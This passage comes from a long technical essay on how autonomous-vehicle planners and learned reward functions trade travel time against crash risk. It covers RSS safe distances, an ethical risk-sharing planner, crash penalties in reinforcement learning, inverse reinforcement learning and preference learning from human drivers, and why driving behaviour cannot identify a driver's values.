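| 1.4 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 77 m (2.6 s) |

The formula doesn't include the value of time or of a life, but the numbers put into it affect both. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane in which everyone keeps a 79-metre gap carries nearly 1,300 cars an hour, and one with 39-metre gaps carries nearly 2,500. Assuming the rear car will brake harder shortens the gap and everybody's journey, but it relies on good tyres and a dry road, and gives the next driver behind less time to react. Assuming the front car will brake more gently also shortens the gap, but the proof no longer holds if that car brakes harder than assumed. If no limit is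 assumed on its braking, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, and to allow different ones for machines, people and bad weather.

The last row of the table uses a human reaction time of 1.4 seconds, which is how long Schumann and colleagues' model takes to react in one simulation. With that reaction time, a person should stay 2.6 seconds behind the car in front. In the earlier headway experiment, people became less comfortable only when the gap shrank to roughly two seconds. At 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is safe under the formula for a person with those reactions only if the car in front brakes at no more than about 6.1 metres per second squared. A driver who keeps that gap is relying on the car ahead not to brake at full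 force, probably without knowing it. But the experiment measured comfort in a simulator, and people may keep different gaps on real motorways.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* adapts the model's rules for traffic moving in the same direction, oncoming traffic, crossing traffic and stationary obstacles, and converts the clearances into penalties in a reward function. This lets a machine learn from near misses as well as crashes. But other rewards can outweigh a penalty, so the reward function alone does not preserve the model's original guarantee.

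### Five principles in one planner

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety determines who would be to blame for a crash, but not how a car should divide a small risk between its passenger and a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents an open-source planner that explicitly divides such risks.

For each candidate path, their planner estimates the risk to every road user. It multiplies the probability of a collision at each moment by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest result along the path. A formula fitted to American crash records estimates the harm from the speeds and masses involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Mass makes a large difference. If a 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes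 by 9.5 metres per second in the formula and the car's by only 0.5. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

One of the five principles sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path above this limit as long as a path below it exists. If none does, the planner ignores time and comfort and picks a path by risk alone. The limit applies to each manoeuvre separately, so small risks can still add up. A car that overtook a thousand times, each time with a one in a million risk, would face a total risk of about one in a thousand.

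The other four principles are terms in the cost function. The Bayes term is the average risk across all road users, and a planner that used only this term would minimise total risk. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin term is the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule or driving a heavy vehicle. It never subtracts all of that risk, so the planner always gives some weight to their safety.

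These terms can favour different paths. Suppose one path gives a driver a risk of 2 in 10,000 and a cyclist a risk of 6 in 10,000, while another gives each of them a risk of 5 in 10,000. In units of one in 10,000, the Bayes term is 4 for the first path and 5 for the second, so it favours the first. The equality term is 4 for the first path and 0 for the second, so it favours the second. With equal weights, the terms add up to 8 for the first path and 5 for the second, so the second is preferred even though its total risk is higher.

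A path that gives both people a risk of 6 leaves the driver worse off than the first path does and the cyclist no safer, yet it scores better, at 6 against 8. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Time, comfort or the maximin term might still favour the first path, and the planner may rarely have such an alternative. But with equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms together always give a better score when the safest person's risk rises, up to the level of the next safest person.

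Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put its own car at about as much risk as the selfish one did, but it put people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less. Harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but for some of the people outside the car it was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute the exception to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk estimates. They left the responsibility term out of these tests because the simulated road users followed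 fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight as an example, with no empirical basis, and said that the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus. Equal weights still favor some principles over others, because the terms have different scales. If a collision has a one in 10,000 chance and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.00005. The maximin term ignores the probability, so it is 0.5 when γ is 1 and still about 0.001 when γ is 10. The choice of γ therefore largely determines how much the worst case counts.

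Four of the five principles are about how to divide risk among people. Only the maximum acceptable risk and the weight given to risk relative to mobility determine how much danger the planner accepts to save time, and the researchers leave others to set both.

### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

Engineers can also train driving software by reinforcement learning. The program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually learns to choose those that earn more reward. The reward function therefore determines how the program trades speed against risk. Knox and colleagues examined 19 published studies of this kind and looked closely at ten of them. Nine gave enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

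Knox and colleagues converted each function's break-even crash rate into a distance. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed when setting out scores the same as staying parked, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) trips for every crash, plus half a trip before the crash. Multiplying that total by the length of a trip gives the break-even distance per crash. In the earlier example, where arriving scores 1 and crashing −999, the car completes 999 trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the break-even rate is one crash every 9,995 km. Goodall gives the average for American drivers as one every 257,000 km. For the break-even rate to match that average, the penalty would have to be about 25,700 times the reward for arriving.

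Knox and colleagues compared the results with the crash rates of American drivers of different ages, and with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, who they assumed crash 37 times as often as sober drivers of the same age. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where such a standard is not a flaw. These were also research programs, not cars on sale, and a low penalty for crashing helps with training. Software that has just started to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with software that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as it improves. The final reward function, which defines good driving, should still contain the realistic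 penalty.

Their inquiries also showed that all eight research teams that described their design process had set the weights by trial and error, adjusting the reward function until the software drove to their satisfaction. A weight chosen this way partly reflects the learning method and the simulator, so it is a poor measure of how bad anyone thinks a crash is. It may also fail in situations the team never tried.

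At least 13 of the 19 functions also included terms that rewarded driving habits instead of results. Staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, for example, usually helps but can be dangerous when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Such terms remain common, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time headway and a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car could collect indefinitely. Measuring results is also difficult. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most people would prefer the second.

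Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths. In 2016 Goodall reported official American values of $9.1 million for preventing a death and $26.44 for an hour of personal travel, which make a death equivalent to about 344,000 hours. In the earlier motorway example, driving at 130 km/h instead of 110 saves about 735,000 hours per expected death, so a car with these weights would choose 130. On the rural interstates that Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied, the higher limit saved only 125,000 hours per death, so the same car would have kept to the lower one. (This counts only time and deaths.)

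A money value can reproduce unfairness in the data used to set it. Goodall imagines software that uses court settlements to decide how much room to give pedestrians in each district. If injured people in poor districts settled for less because they needed the money, the car would pass closer to pedestrians there.

### Rewards and risk limits since 2025

Recent reward functions can look just as lenient when examined on their own. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the destination and deducts 50 for a collision. If a parked car scores zero and we ignore the rewards that accrue along the way, driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than two trips in three end in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving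 and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By the same calculation, driving scores better than staying parked even if the car hits a pedestrian on nearly five trips in eight.

These figures don't show that the trained cars drive recklessly, because safe reinforcement learning usually tracks danger separately from reward and aims to keep it within a limit, much like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner. That limit mostly takes the place of a realistic crash penalty. How much such a car will risk to save time therefore depends on the limit as well as the reward.

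*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates the reward for each 3.2 seconds of driving by multiplying progress by factors for speed, comfort, time to collision and position on the road, instead of adding them. In a weighted sum, a car can make up for a dangerous gap by going faster. With multiplication, a poor factor for time to collision can remove up to 90% of the reward for progress, however much progress the car makes. Separate penalties apply when a collision is very close. A collision, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, scores −5 for the whole stretch. The car also loses any reward it might have earned afterwards, so the real penalty is larger than 5 points.

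In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) train driving software through self-play, in which many simulated cars learn by driving among each other. Each car has its own randomly drawn penalty weights for collisions, red lights and harsh manoeuvres, and the software receives these weights as input. A car gains 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. If it hits another vehicle at 10 metres per second, it loses twice its collision weight, which can be anything from 0 to 1. For about one car in eight, that penalty is smaller than the reward for a single waypoint.

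The purpose is to fill the simulated roads with varied drivers, including bad ones. But because the weights are inputs, an engineer could in principle train the software once and then choose how cautious it should be. Knox and colleagues saw a similar advantage in methods that set the weights after training, because a car could then adapt when fuel prices change. Someone would still have to choose the weight on a crash or find a way to learn it from human drivers.

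## Learning the trade-off from human drivers

Engineers who don't want to choose how much weight to give a crash can try to learn it from people. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded drivers, but it doesn't produce a weight. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the recordings the reward function that the drivers seem to have been pursuing. Preference learning fits a reward function to people's judgments of which of two drives is better. These last two methods do produce weights, but in some of the best-documented driving experiments, the researchers set the weight on a crash by hand or ruled crashes out in advance.

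### Copying what drivers did

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. For driving, it pairs what the car's sensors registered at each moment with what the driver did next. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, predicts the driver's action from the sensor data. Training compares each prediction with the real action and changes the numbers slightly to shrink the error, repeating this across all the recordings. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau reported training a network this way to turn camera images into steering angles for an experimental vehicle called NavLab.

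If the recorded drivers keep a gap of 1.5 seconds in dense traffic, the network will tend to keep the same gap. To make the car more cautious, an engineer would have to change the recordings, for example by leaving out drivers who follow too closely, because the program contains no number that the engineer could raise instead.

A network trained to copy human drivers can still trade speed against risk differently from them. If half the drivers stop behind a parked van and half pass it at 30 km/h, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict 15 km/h, which none of them chose. Engineers can avoid this by having the network predict probabilities for several distinct paths. A simple error measure also gives the same penalty for drifting 30 centimetres towards a cyclist as towards an empty verge.

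Small errors build up as well. A car that drifts a little ends up where the recorded drivers rarely were, so the network has few examples to learn from there and is more likely to err again. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000 decisions on average, and makes only bad decisions after its first error. In a minute of driving it will make about 18 bad decisions on average, compared with 0.06 if it recovered at once. One remedy is to let the network drive in a simulator during training, while a second network learns to tell its driving from a person's. The first network is rewarded whenever the second mistakes its driving for a person's. In simulations of a Los Angeles highway, networks trained this way changed lanes about as often as people do.

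### Working back to a reward function

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the reverse problem of finding the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. There is always more than one. For instance, if every outcome earns zero, all ways of driving are equally good, so the driver's way is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb gives a usable answer, but the driver's behaviour alone does not determine it.

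Abbeel and Ng found a way for a machine to learn from an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. They describe driving by features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or closeness to other cars, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm only has to match the expert's average features, because its average reward will then match too, whatever the expert's weights are.

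Suppose a driver is scored from 0 to 1 on two features, progress and time spent too close to another car. The expert averages 0.8 and 0.1, and the machine's first policy averages 0.9 and 0.5. One version of the algorithm sets the weights by subtracting the machine's averages from the expert's, which gives −0.1 for progress and −0.4 for closeness. Since both weights are negative, the best policy is to stay parked, which scores 0 on both features. The mix of the two policies that comes closest to the expert keeps the car parked on about 27% of trips and averages 0.65 and 0.36. Subtracting those from the expert's averages gives new weights of 0.15 and −0.26, which reward progress and penalize closeness, so the next policy drives again but keeps more distance. The rounds continue until the averages nearly match. The weights in each round are steps in a search rather than estimates of what the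 expert wanted, as the first set shows by penalizing progress.

In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) ran this algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. Their car could steer at three angles, while the car in Abbeel and Ng's simulation could only jump to the next lane. After 90 demonstrations and six rounds, it avoided every wall and obstacle in the tests. But the researchers had set its acceleration to zero, so it did not learn how to choose its speed.

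Its weights also depend on which situations came up in the demonstrations. One of the highest was for having something very close to the side of the car, because the expert often drove in the lane next to the highway wall. Distances that never came up got a weight of zero, even though the expert may have cared about them. Similarly, demonstrations by a driver who never crashes don't directly show how bad a crash would be.

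A weighted sum is too simple to represent some driving habits. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) includes a demonstration in which a driver on a simulated highway keeps the speed down near police cars. Adding a score for speed to a score for police cars cannot represent this habit, because the value of speed depends on whether police are near. The paper's method learns reward functions that can represent this dependence. A real driver who behaved this way would be trading time against the price of a ticket, and a machine that copied the reward function would do the same.

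### Making costly paths unlikely

Real drivers are inconsistent, so usually no sensible set of weights makes everything they do optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) handles this by giving each path a probability proportional to e^(−cost), so drivers in the model sometimes choose higher-cost paths. A path whose cost is one unit higher than another's is 37% as likely to be chosen, and a path whose cost is three units higher is 5% as likely.

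Many probability distributions would reproduce the recorded drivers' average features. The model uses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out of those that match, so it adds no preference beyond what the match requires. If three routes between two places are equally good, each gets a probability of one third. An earlier kind of model assigned probabilities turn by turn. If two of the three routes shared their first turn, it would give them a quarter each and the third route a half, though the driver has no reason to prefer the third.

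Training starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how likely each path would be under them. It then compares the average features of those paths with the recorded averages. If the modelled drivers follow other cars more closely than real drivers do, training raises the penalty on closeness, and if they drive more slowly, it raises the reward for speed. When all the averages match, the weights are also the ones that make the recorded driving most probable.

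Ziebart and colleagues applied this to routes, using GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The model learned a penalty in seconds for each type of turn and each mile of local road. The penalty for a turn combines everything drivers dislike about it, including delay, stress and danger, so it cannot show how many seconds are due to danger alone.

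### What two choices imply

Choices can show how much weight a driver gives to death itself. A driver might accept an added death risk of 1 in ten million to save 4 minutes, much as in the earlier motorway example, but refuse an added risk of 3 in ten million for the same saving. Dividing 4 minutes by the accepted risk gives an upper limit of 40 million minutes per death, since with any higher weight the risk would outweigh the time saved. Dividing by the refused risk gives a lower limit of about 13 million in the same way. At 15 euros an hour, this range corresponds to a value of a statistical life between 3.3 and 10 million euros.

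These limits assume that the driver never makes a mistake. A noisy-choice model drops that assumption. If *t* is the number of minutes saved, *p* the added risk and *W* the weight in minutes per death, the probability of accepting is

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*t* − *Wp*)))

where *β* measures how consistently the driver follows the weight. When the gain and the loss are equal, the driver accepts half the time. With a *β* of 1 per minute, an offer worth 2 minutes on balance is accepted 88% of the time.

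Suppose an observer considers five weights equally likely before seeing any choices. For each weight, the observer calculates the chance that a driver with that weight would make both choices, then divides that chance by the sum of all five chances.

| Weight (million minutes per death) | Chance of both choices, *β* = 1 | Probability of this weight, *β* = 1 | Probability of this weight, *β* = 0.25 |
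|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 18% |
| 20 | 78% | 48% | 24% |
| 40 | 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% | 16% |

A weight of 10 million is outside the strict limits but keeps a 16% probability, because the driver may have refused the second offer by mistake. If the driver made the same two choices five times, the probability of 20 million would rise to about 90%. In the last column, however, the driver is less consistent, and the same two choices leave all five weights plausible, with 40 million now the most likely. The observer therefore has to know how consistent the driver is, or estimate it from the same choices.

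*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes the same *β* and sets it to 1. This doesn't restrict the model, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling *β*, and only the ratios between weights matter. In the two-choice example, the weight on a minute is fixed at 1, so rescaling the weights can't take the place of changing *β*.

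The example is also tidier than any road, because nobody offers drivers a stated risk.

### Weights from recorded traffic

Wu and colleagues learned their weights from recordings of American roundabouts, including 233 encounters between a car trying to merge and one already inside. To calculate probabilities, their program compares the path each driver took with alternatives, and it generates only alternatives without a collision. This is efficient, but it means the weights describe how people choose among collision-free paths. The speed feature penalises driving below the limit as much as driving above it, so it can't represent a driver who prefers to drive slightly above it. The researchers also fitted a single reward function to all drivers, and they describe that function as an average.

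In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted separate weights to individual drivers. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, from a public recording of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, made between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m. Each vehicle was in view for about a minute. They divided its journey into 50 five-second segments and used 35 to learn the weights and 15 to test them.

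For each stretch, their program generates about 30 paths that the driver might have taken, combining different final speeds with staying in the lane or moving left or right. It simulates how the surrounding cars would react to each path and scores the result on speed, comfort, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how hard other drivers would have to brake. The score for closeness to the car in front is e^(−*h*), where *h* is the time headway in seconds, so a one-second gap scores 0.37 and a two-second gap 0.14. Training adjusts the weight of each factor to make the driver's real paths as probable as possible.

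Most of the drivers gave considerable weight to keeping away from the cars in front and behind, but they differed in how much they valued speed, comfort and consideration for others. One driver's weights put speed above comfort and strongly penalised making other people brake. The model gave a nearly 75% probability that this driver would overtake on the right, where no one would have to slow down much, and the driver did. For another driver, who cared mainly about comfort, it gave an 88% probability of staying in a slower lane.

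Huang and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint of the model's three most likely paths. The average error was 2.07 metres with personal weights, 2.68 metres with a single set of weights for everyone, and 4.50 metres with a conventional rule-based traffic model. The comparison with the rule-based model favours the learned weights, because their error was based on the best of three predicted paths and the rule-based model produced only one.

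Comparing personal with shared weights is fairer, but the gap between them probably overstates how stable a driver's preferences are. Fifty five-second stretches don't fit into a minute without overlapping, so many of the test stretches must share traffic with the training ones. The main test also used the recorded movements of surrounding cars as a forecast. When the program had to predict those movements itself, the advantage of personal weights shrank from about 0.6 metres to 0.4.

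Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on a collision at −10 instead of learning it from the recordings, because this made the model more accurate. Their results therefore describe how drivers balance speed against following distance and comfort. Turning that balance into minutes per death would take a separate estimate of how much each tenth of a second of headway changes the chance of dying.

Engineers later used a similar division of labour in a self-driving car that drove through dense traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Its planner learned from expert drivers how to score candidate paths, which covered things that are hard to specify, such as speed profiles and clearances. Other parts of the design kept the car away from obviously unsafe paths. This seems a sensible way to imitate how people drive without imitating their crashes, but the designers still have to set the most important weight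 themselves.

### Caution or a pessimistic forecast

A driver who stays well back may think a crash would be terrible, or may think the car in front is very likely to brake. The methods so far attribute all of this caution to the weights, because they assume the driver knows the true probabilities. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) tried to infer both the weights and the driver's beliefs about the probabilities.

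In their model, a driver considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. Suppose a short gap carries a penalty of 10 if the car in front brakes and 1 if it doesn't. If the true probability of braking is 30%, the expected penalty is 3.7. A driver who thinks the probability could be between 50% and 85% would assume 85%, expect a penalty of 8.65, and so keep a longer gap, even with the same weights. A driver who considers only the true probability is risk-neutral, as the standard method assumes all drivers are.

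Ten people sat in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front had a 30% chance each of accelerating, braking or carrying on, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each participant drove for one minute to practise, one to provide training data and one as a test.

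One participant stayed about six car lengths back on average. For this driver, the model inferred a probability range of roughly 50% to 85% for braking and predicted the gap 22% more accurately than the standard method did. Another participant stayed about three car lengths back, and the inferred probabilities were close to the true ones. The improvement for this driver was under 3%. The average improvement across all ten participants was about 11%.

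The model's account of what drivers believe is less reliable than its predictions. A third participant often braked in advance to keep a safe distance, yet according to the fitted model, this person considered braking by the car in front very unlikely and was unsure only about how often it would accelerate. Those beliefs would be odd for a cautious driver, and may instead result from fitting a flexible model to one minute of data. Singh and colleagues attribute some wrong predictions for the most cautious participant to overfitting, meaning that the model had picked up chance features of the training minute. Crashing in a simulator is also harmless, and the participants had instructions to follow closely, so the gaps they kept don't show what they would accept on a motorway.

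The weights are the more important result here. For the same recording of the third participant, the weight on falling too far behind was 0.64 when the model allowed for distorted probabilities and 0.23 when it didn't. (The weights in each version add up to 1.) An engineer estimating how much this person cared about keeping up would get an answer almost three times as large by changing an assumption about what the person believed.

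### Asking which drive is better

In preference learning, people watch two drives through the same scene, or ride along in a simulator, and say which they prefer. They don't have to drive themselves. A network gives each drive a score, and training adjusts the network until the preferred drives tend to score higher. The usual formula is the noisy-choice model again, in which the probability of preferring drive A to drive B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*A* − *B*))), where *A* and *B* are the drives' scores. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy to earn high scores.

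Suppose two drives are equally cautious but one is 20 seconds faster, and 62% of people prefer the faster one. The difference in score is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, so 20 seconds are worth half a point. In another pair, 73% prefer the drive that keeps a one-second longer gap but takes 20 seconds more. It scores about 1 point higher despite losing half a point for the delay, so the longer gap must be worth 1.5 points. If scores add up in this simple way, people would accept a minute's delay for the longer gap.

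Nobody had to state this trade-off. It comes from how people judge driving, which can differ from how they drive. For most people in Basu's simulator study, a reward function fitted to their answers would have produced a more cautious car than one fitted to their own driving.

But people watching a video can't tell a risk of one in ten million from a risk of three in ten million, so they will judge by short gaps and hard braking, which are imperfect signs of danger. They may prefer a car that passes a line of parked vans smoothly at 50 km/h to one that slows down for no visible reason. The answers also depend on who gives them, since a viewer who imagines sitting in the car may not give much thought to the cyclist beside it.

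### Combining the methods in current driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a network that turns camera images into a planned path, usually without hand-written rules in between. In 2025 and 2026, developers commonly start by training such a model to imitate a large collection of recorded driving, because this is an easy way to teach it ordinary competence. They can then refine it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it can train on crashes, which the recordings hardly ever contain. The reward may be a formula, as in *Beyond Policy Support*, or may come from human comparisons.

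Refinement changes the trade-off that the model learned from drivers. Developers often limit this change by penalising the model for departing from its imitation-trained version, so that it doesn't exploit quirks of the simulator. Under a standard penalty of this kind, the best policy multiplies each path's old probability by e^(−cost/*τ*), where *τ* is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The larger *τ* is, the less the reward function affects the model's choices and the closer the model stays to human habits.

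In the earlier example of a van blocking part of the lane, stopping had a penalty of 22 points, passing slowly 10 and passing at full speed 12. Suppose that 10% of recorded drivers stopped, 30% passed slowly and 60% passed at full speed, and that the model trained to imitate them chooses these actions in the same proportions.

| *τ* | Stop | Pass slowly | Pass at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10% | 30% | 60% |
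| 10 | 4% | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

Even with the same recordings and crash penalty, the car may pass at full speed most of the time or hardly ever, and someone who read only the reward function could not tell which. Self-play, as Sisask and colleagues used it, moves further from human drivers because the cars' penalties are drawn at random.

To find out how refinement changed the balance between speed and safety, developers have to measure both collisions and travel time on the same routes before and after. For example, if collisions fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 km while the average speed drops from 40 to 38 km/h, the car spends about 13 more hours on the road over that distance to avoid four collisions, or a little over three hours for each. If collisions fall and the car also gets faster, it has become better at driving. This doesn't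 show whether it now gives safety more or less weight, because a skilful driver can be both faster and safer than a clumsy one who cares more about avoiding a crash.

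## Why driving behaviour does not reveal a driver's values

The driver in the two-choice example, who accepted a risk of 1 in ten million to save 4 minutes but refused 3 in ten million, seemed to weight a death at between about 13 and 40 million minutes. This assumes that he knew how much time he would save. If he wrongly believed he was saving 8 minutes, as someone with the time-saving bias might on a fast road, the same choices imply twice the weight, between about 27 and 80 million minutes, and twice the value of a statistical life, between 6.7 and 20 million euros. An observer who sees only his choices cannot tell which range is right.

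### Three drivers who make the same choices

At least three kinds of driver would choose this way. The last two columns show the net value, in minutes, that each places on the two offers.

| Driver | Expected saving | Enjoyment of speed | Weight (million minutes per death) | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 4 min | none | 20 | +2 | −2 |
| Mistaken about time | 8 min | none | 40 | +4 | −4 |
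| Enjoys speed | 4 min | worth 4 min | 40 | +4 | −4 |

An automated car should treat these drivers differently. Suppose a faster setting would save 3 minutes for an added risk of 1 in ten million. The well-informed driver would give up at most 2 minutes to avoid that risk, so his car should use the setting. The mistaken driver would give up as many as 4, so his car should not, although he would choose the setting himself because he expects it to save 6. A car that copies his behaviour repeats his mistake, and to correct it the car needs evidence beyond his driving that he is mistaken. If he in fact enjoys speed, the correction takes away a pleasure that he thought was worth the risk.

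Recording more choices of this kind would not help. Suppose a driver believes that he saves *a* times the true number of minutes *t*, and that the added risk is *b* times the true risk *p*. In the noisy-choice model, he accepts an offer with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*at* − *Wbp*)))

where *W* is his weight on a death and *β* is his consistency. Unlimited choices would reveal *βa* and *βbW*, which are two numbers, but the formula has four unknowns. Dividing the second number by the first gives *Wb*/*a*, which equals the weight only if the driver misjudges time and risk by the same factor. The mistaken driver with a *β* of 1 makes exactly the same choices, equally often, as the well-informed driver with a *β* of 2.

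This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data could not single out one explanation. In the extreme case described earlier, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the ranking of actions.

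Watching the same person in other circumstances can remove more of the ambiguity about their values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, studies people who choose noisily in the way that maximum-entropy methods assume. Even perfect knowledge of such a person's behaviour in one environment does not determine their reward function. Seeing them act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, can determine it up to a constant. But this result depends on knowing how the person's choices follow from their rewards, which the observer of the mistaken driver doesn't know.

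### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. To learn a driver's values, an observer has to infer both parts from the behaviour they produce together.

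An observer cannot work out a driver's values from their driving without further assumptions. For any reward function the observer proposes, some planner would turn it into the observed driving. Such a planner could even ignore the reward function and drive that way regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings would not solve the problem. A machine acting on the person's behalf can therefore serve them badly. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour, it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

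When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any such program also describes the driving, because running the planner on the reward function produces the driving. So no pair can be much simpler than the driving itself.

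Adding a few lines to a description of the driving turns it into a pair made up of values and a planner. In one such pair, the driver has no preferences and the planner drives this way regardless. In another, the driver's only preference is to drive exactly this way, and the planner always acts on it. Both are about as simple as a pair can be, and neither contains anything about time or safety.

Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation also barely changes its length, because the program only has to minimise where the original maximises. The reversed explanation describes a driver who wants to crash and arrive late, but whose planner always picks the worst action by his own standards, so he drives just as carefully as someone who wants to arrive safely. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising programs that take long to run, and found that this does not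 remove the problem.

Their last step is weaker. They conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to include many facts about human error. For example, an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational.

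However, if behaviour really comes from goals and errors, listing them may be the shortest way to describe it, even if the explanation is complex. A physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that has ever happened, but people don't distrust simple laws for that reason.

Even if the conjecture is false, we cannot use simplicity to determine what the driver values. An observer with recordings at many speeds might well discover Svenson's percentage rule, because the alternative, a weight on death that changes with speed in the same pattern, is more complicated. But the driver might follow the rule because he believes the percentage increase in speed measures the time saved, or because he enjoys a large percentage increase, and these explanations are equally simple. The rule is a mistake in the planner under the first explanation, but under the second it is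 part of the reward function and not a mistake.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A passenger who hears the driver promise to save 8 minutes will call this a mistake because she assumes he wants to actually save time. An engineer can build in the same assumption, but has to justify it with something other than recordings of driving, which could not confirm it.

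### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

Any model of how drivers make mistakes will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in such a model can enormously distort the inferred reward function. They constructed a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under some reward functions the recorded actions become far more likely while nearly identical actions do not. An observer who doesn't know about this quirk infers the wrong reward function from every recording.

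Real drivers are unlikely to deviate from a model only in the exact actions that somebody happened to record. Hong and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming, roughly, that a choice which becomes less likely as a weight rises does not become more likely again as it rises further. They then prove that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

where *D* measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and is zero if they match. The constant *c* measures how sharply the choices respond to the weights. A better model of the driver therefore gives a better guarantee, though a slow one. Halving *D* halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

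The guarantee is weakest when a driver nearly always makes the same choice. In the noisy-choice model, *c* is about 13 times smaller for a driver who accepts 98% of offers than for one who accepts half, so the upper limit on the squared error is about 13 times larger. Drivers refuse almost every crash risk they notice, and would do so whether they weighted a death at 40 million minutes or 400 million.

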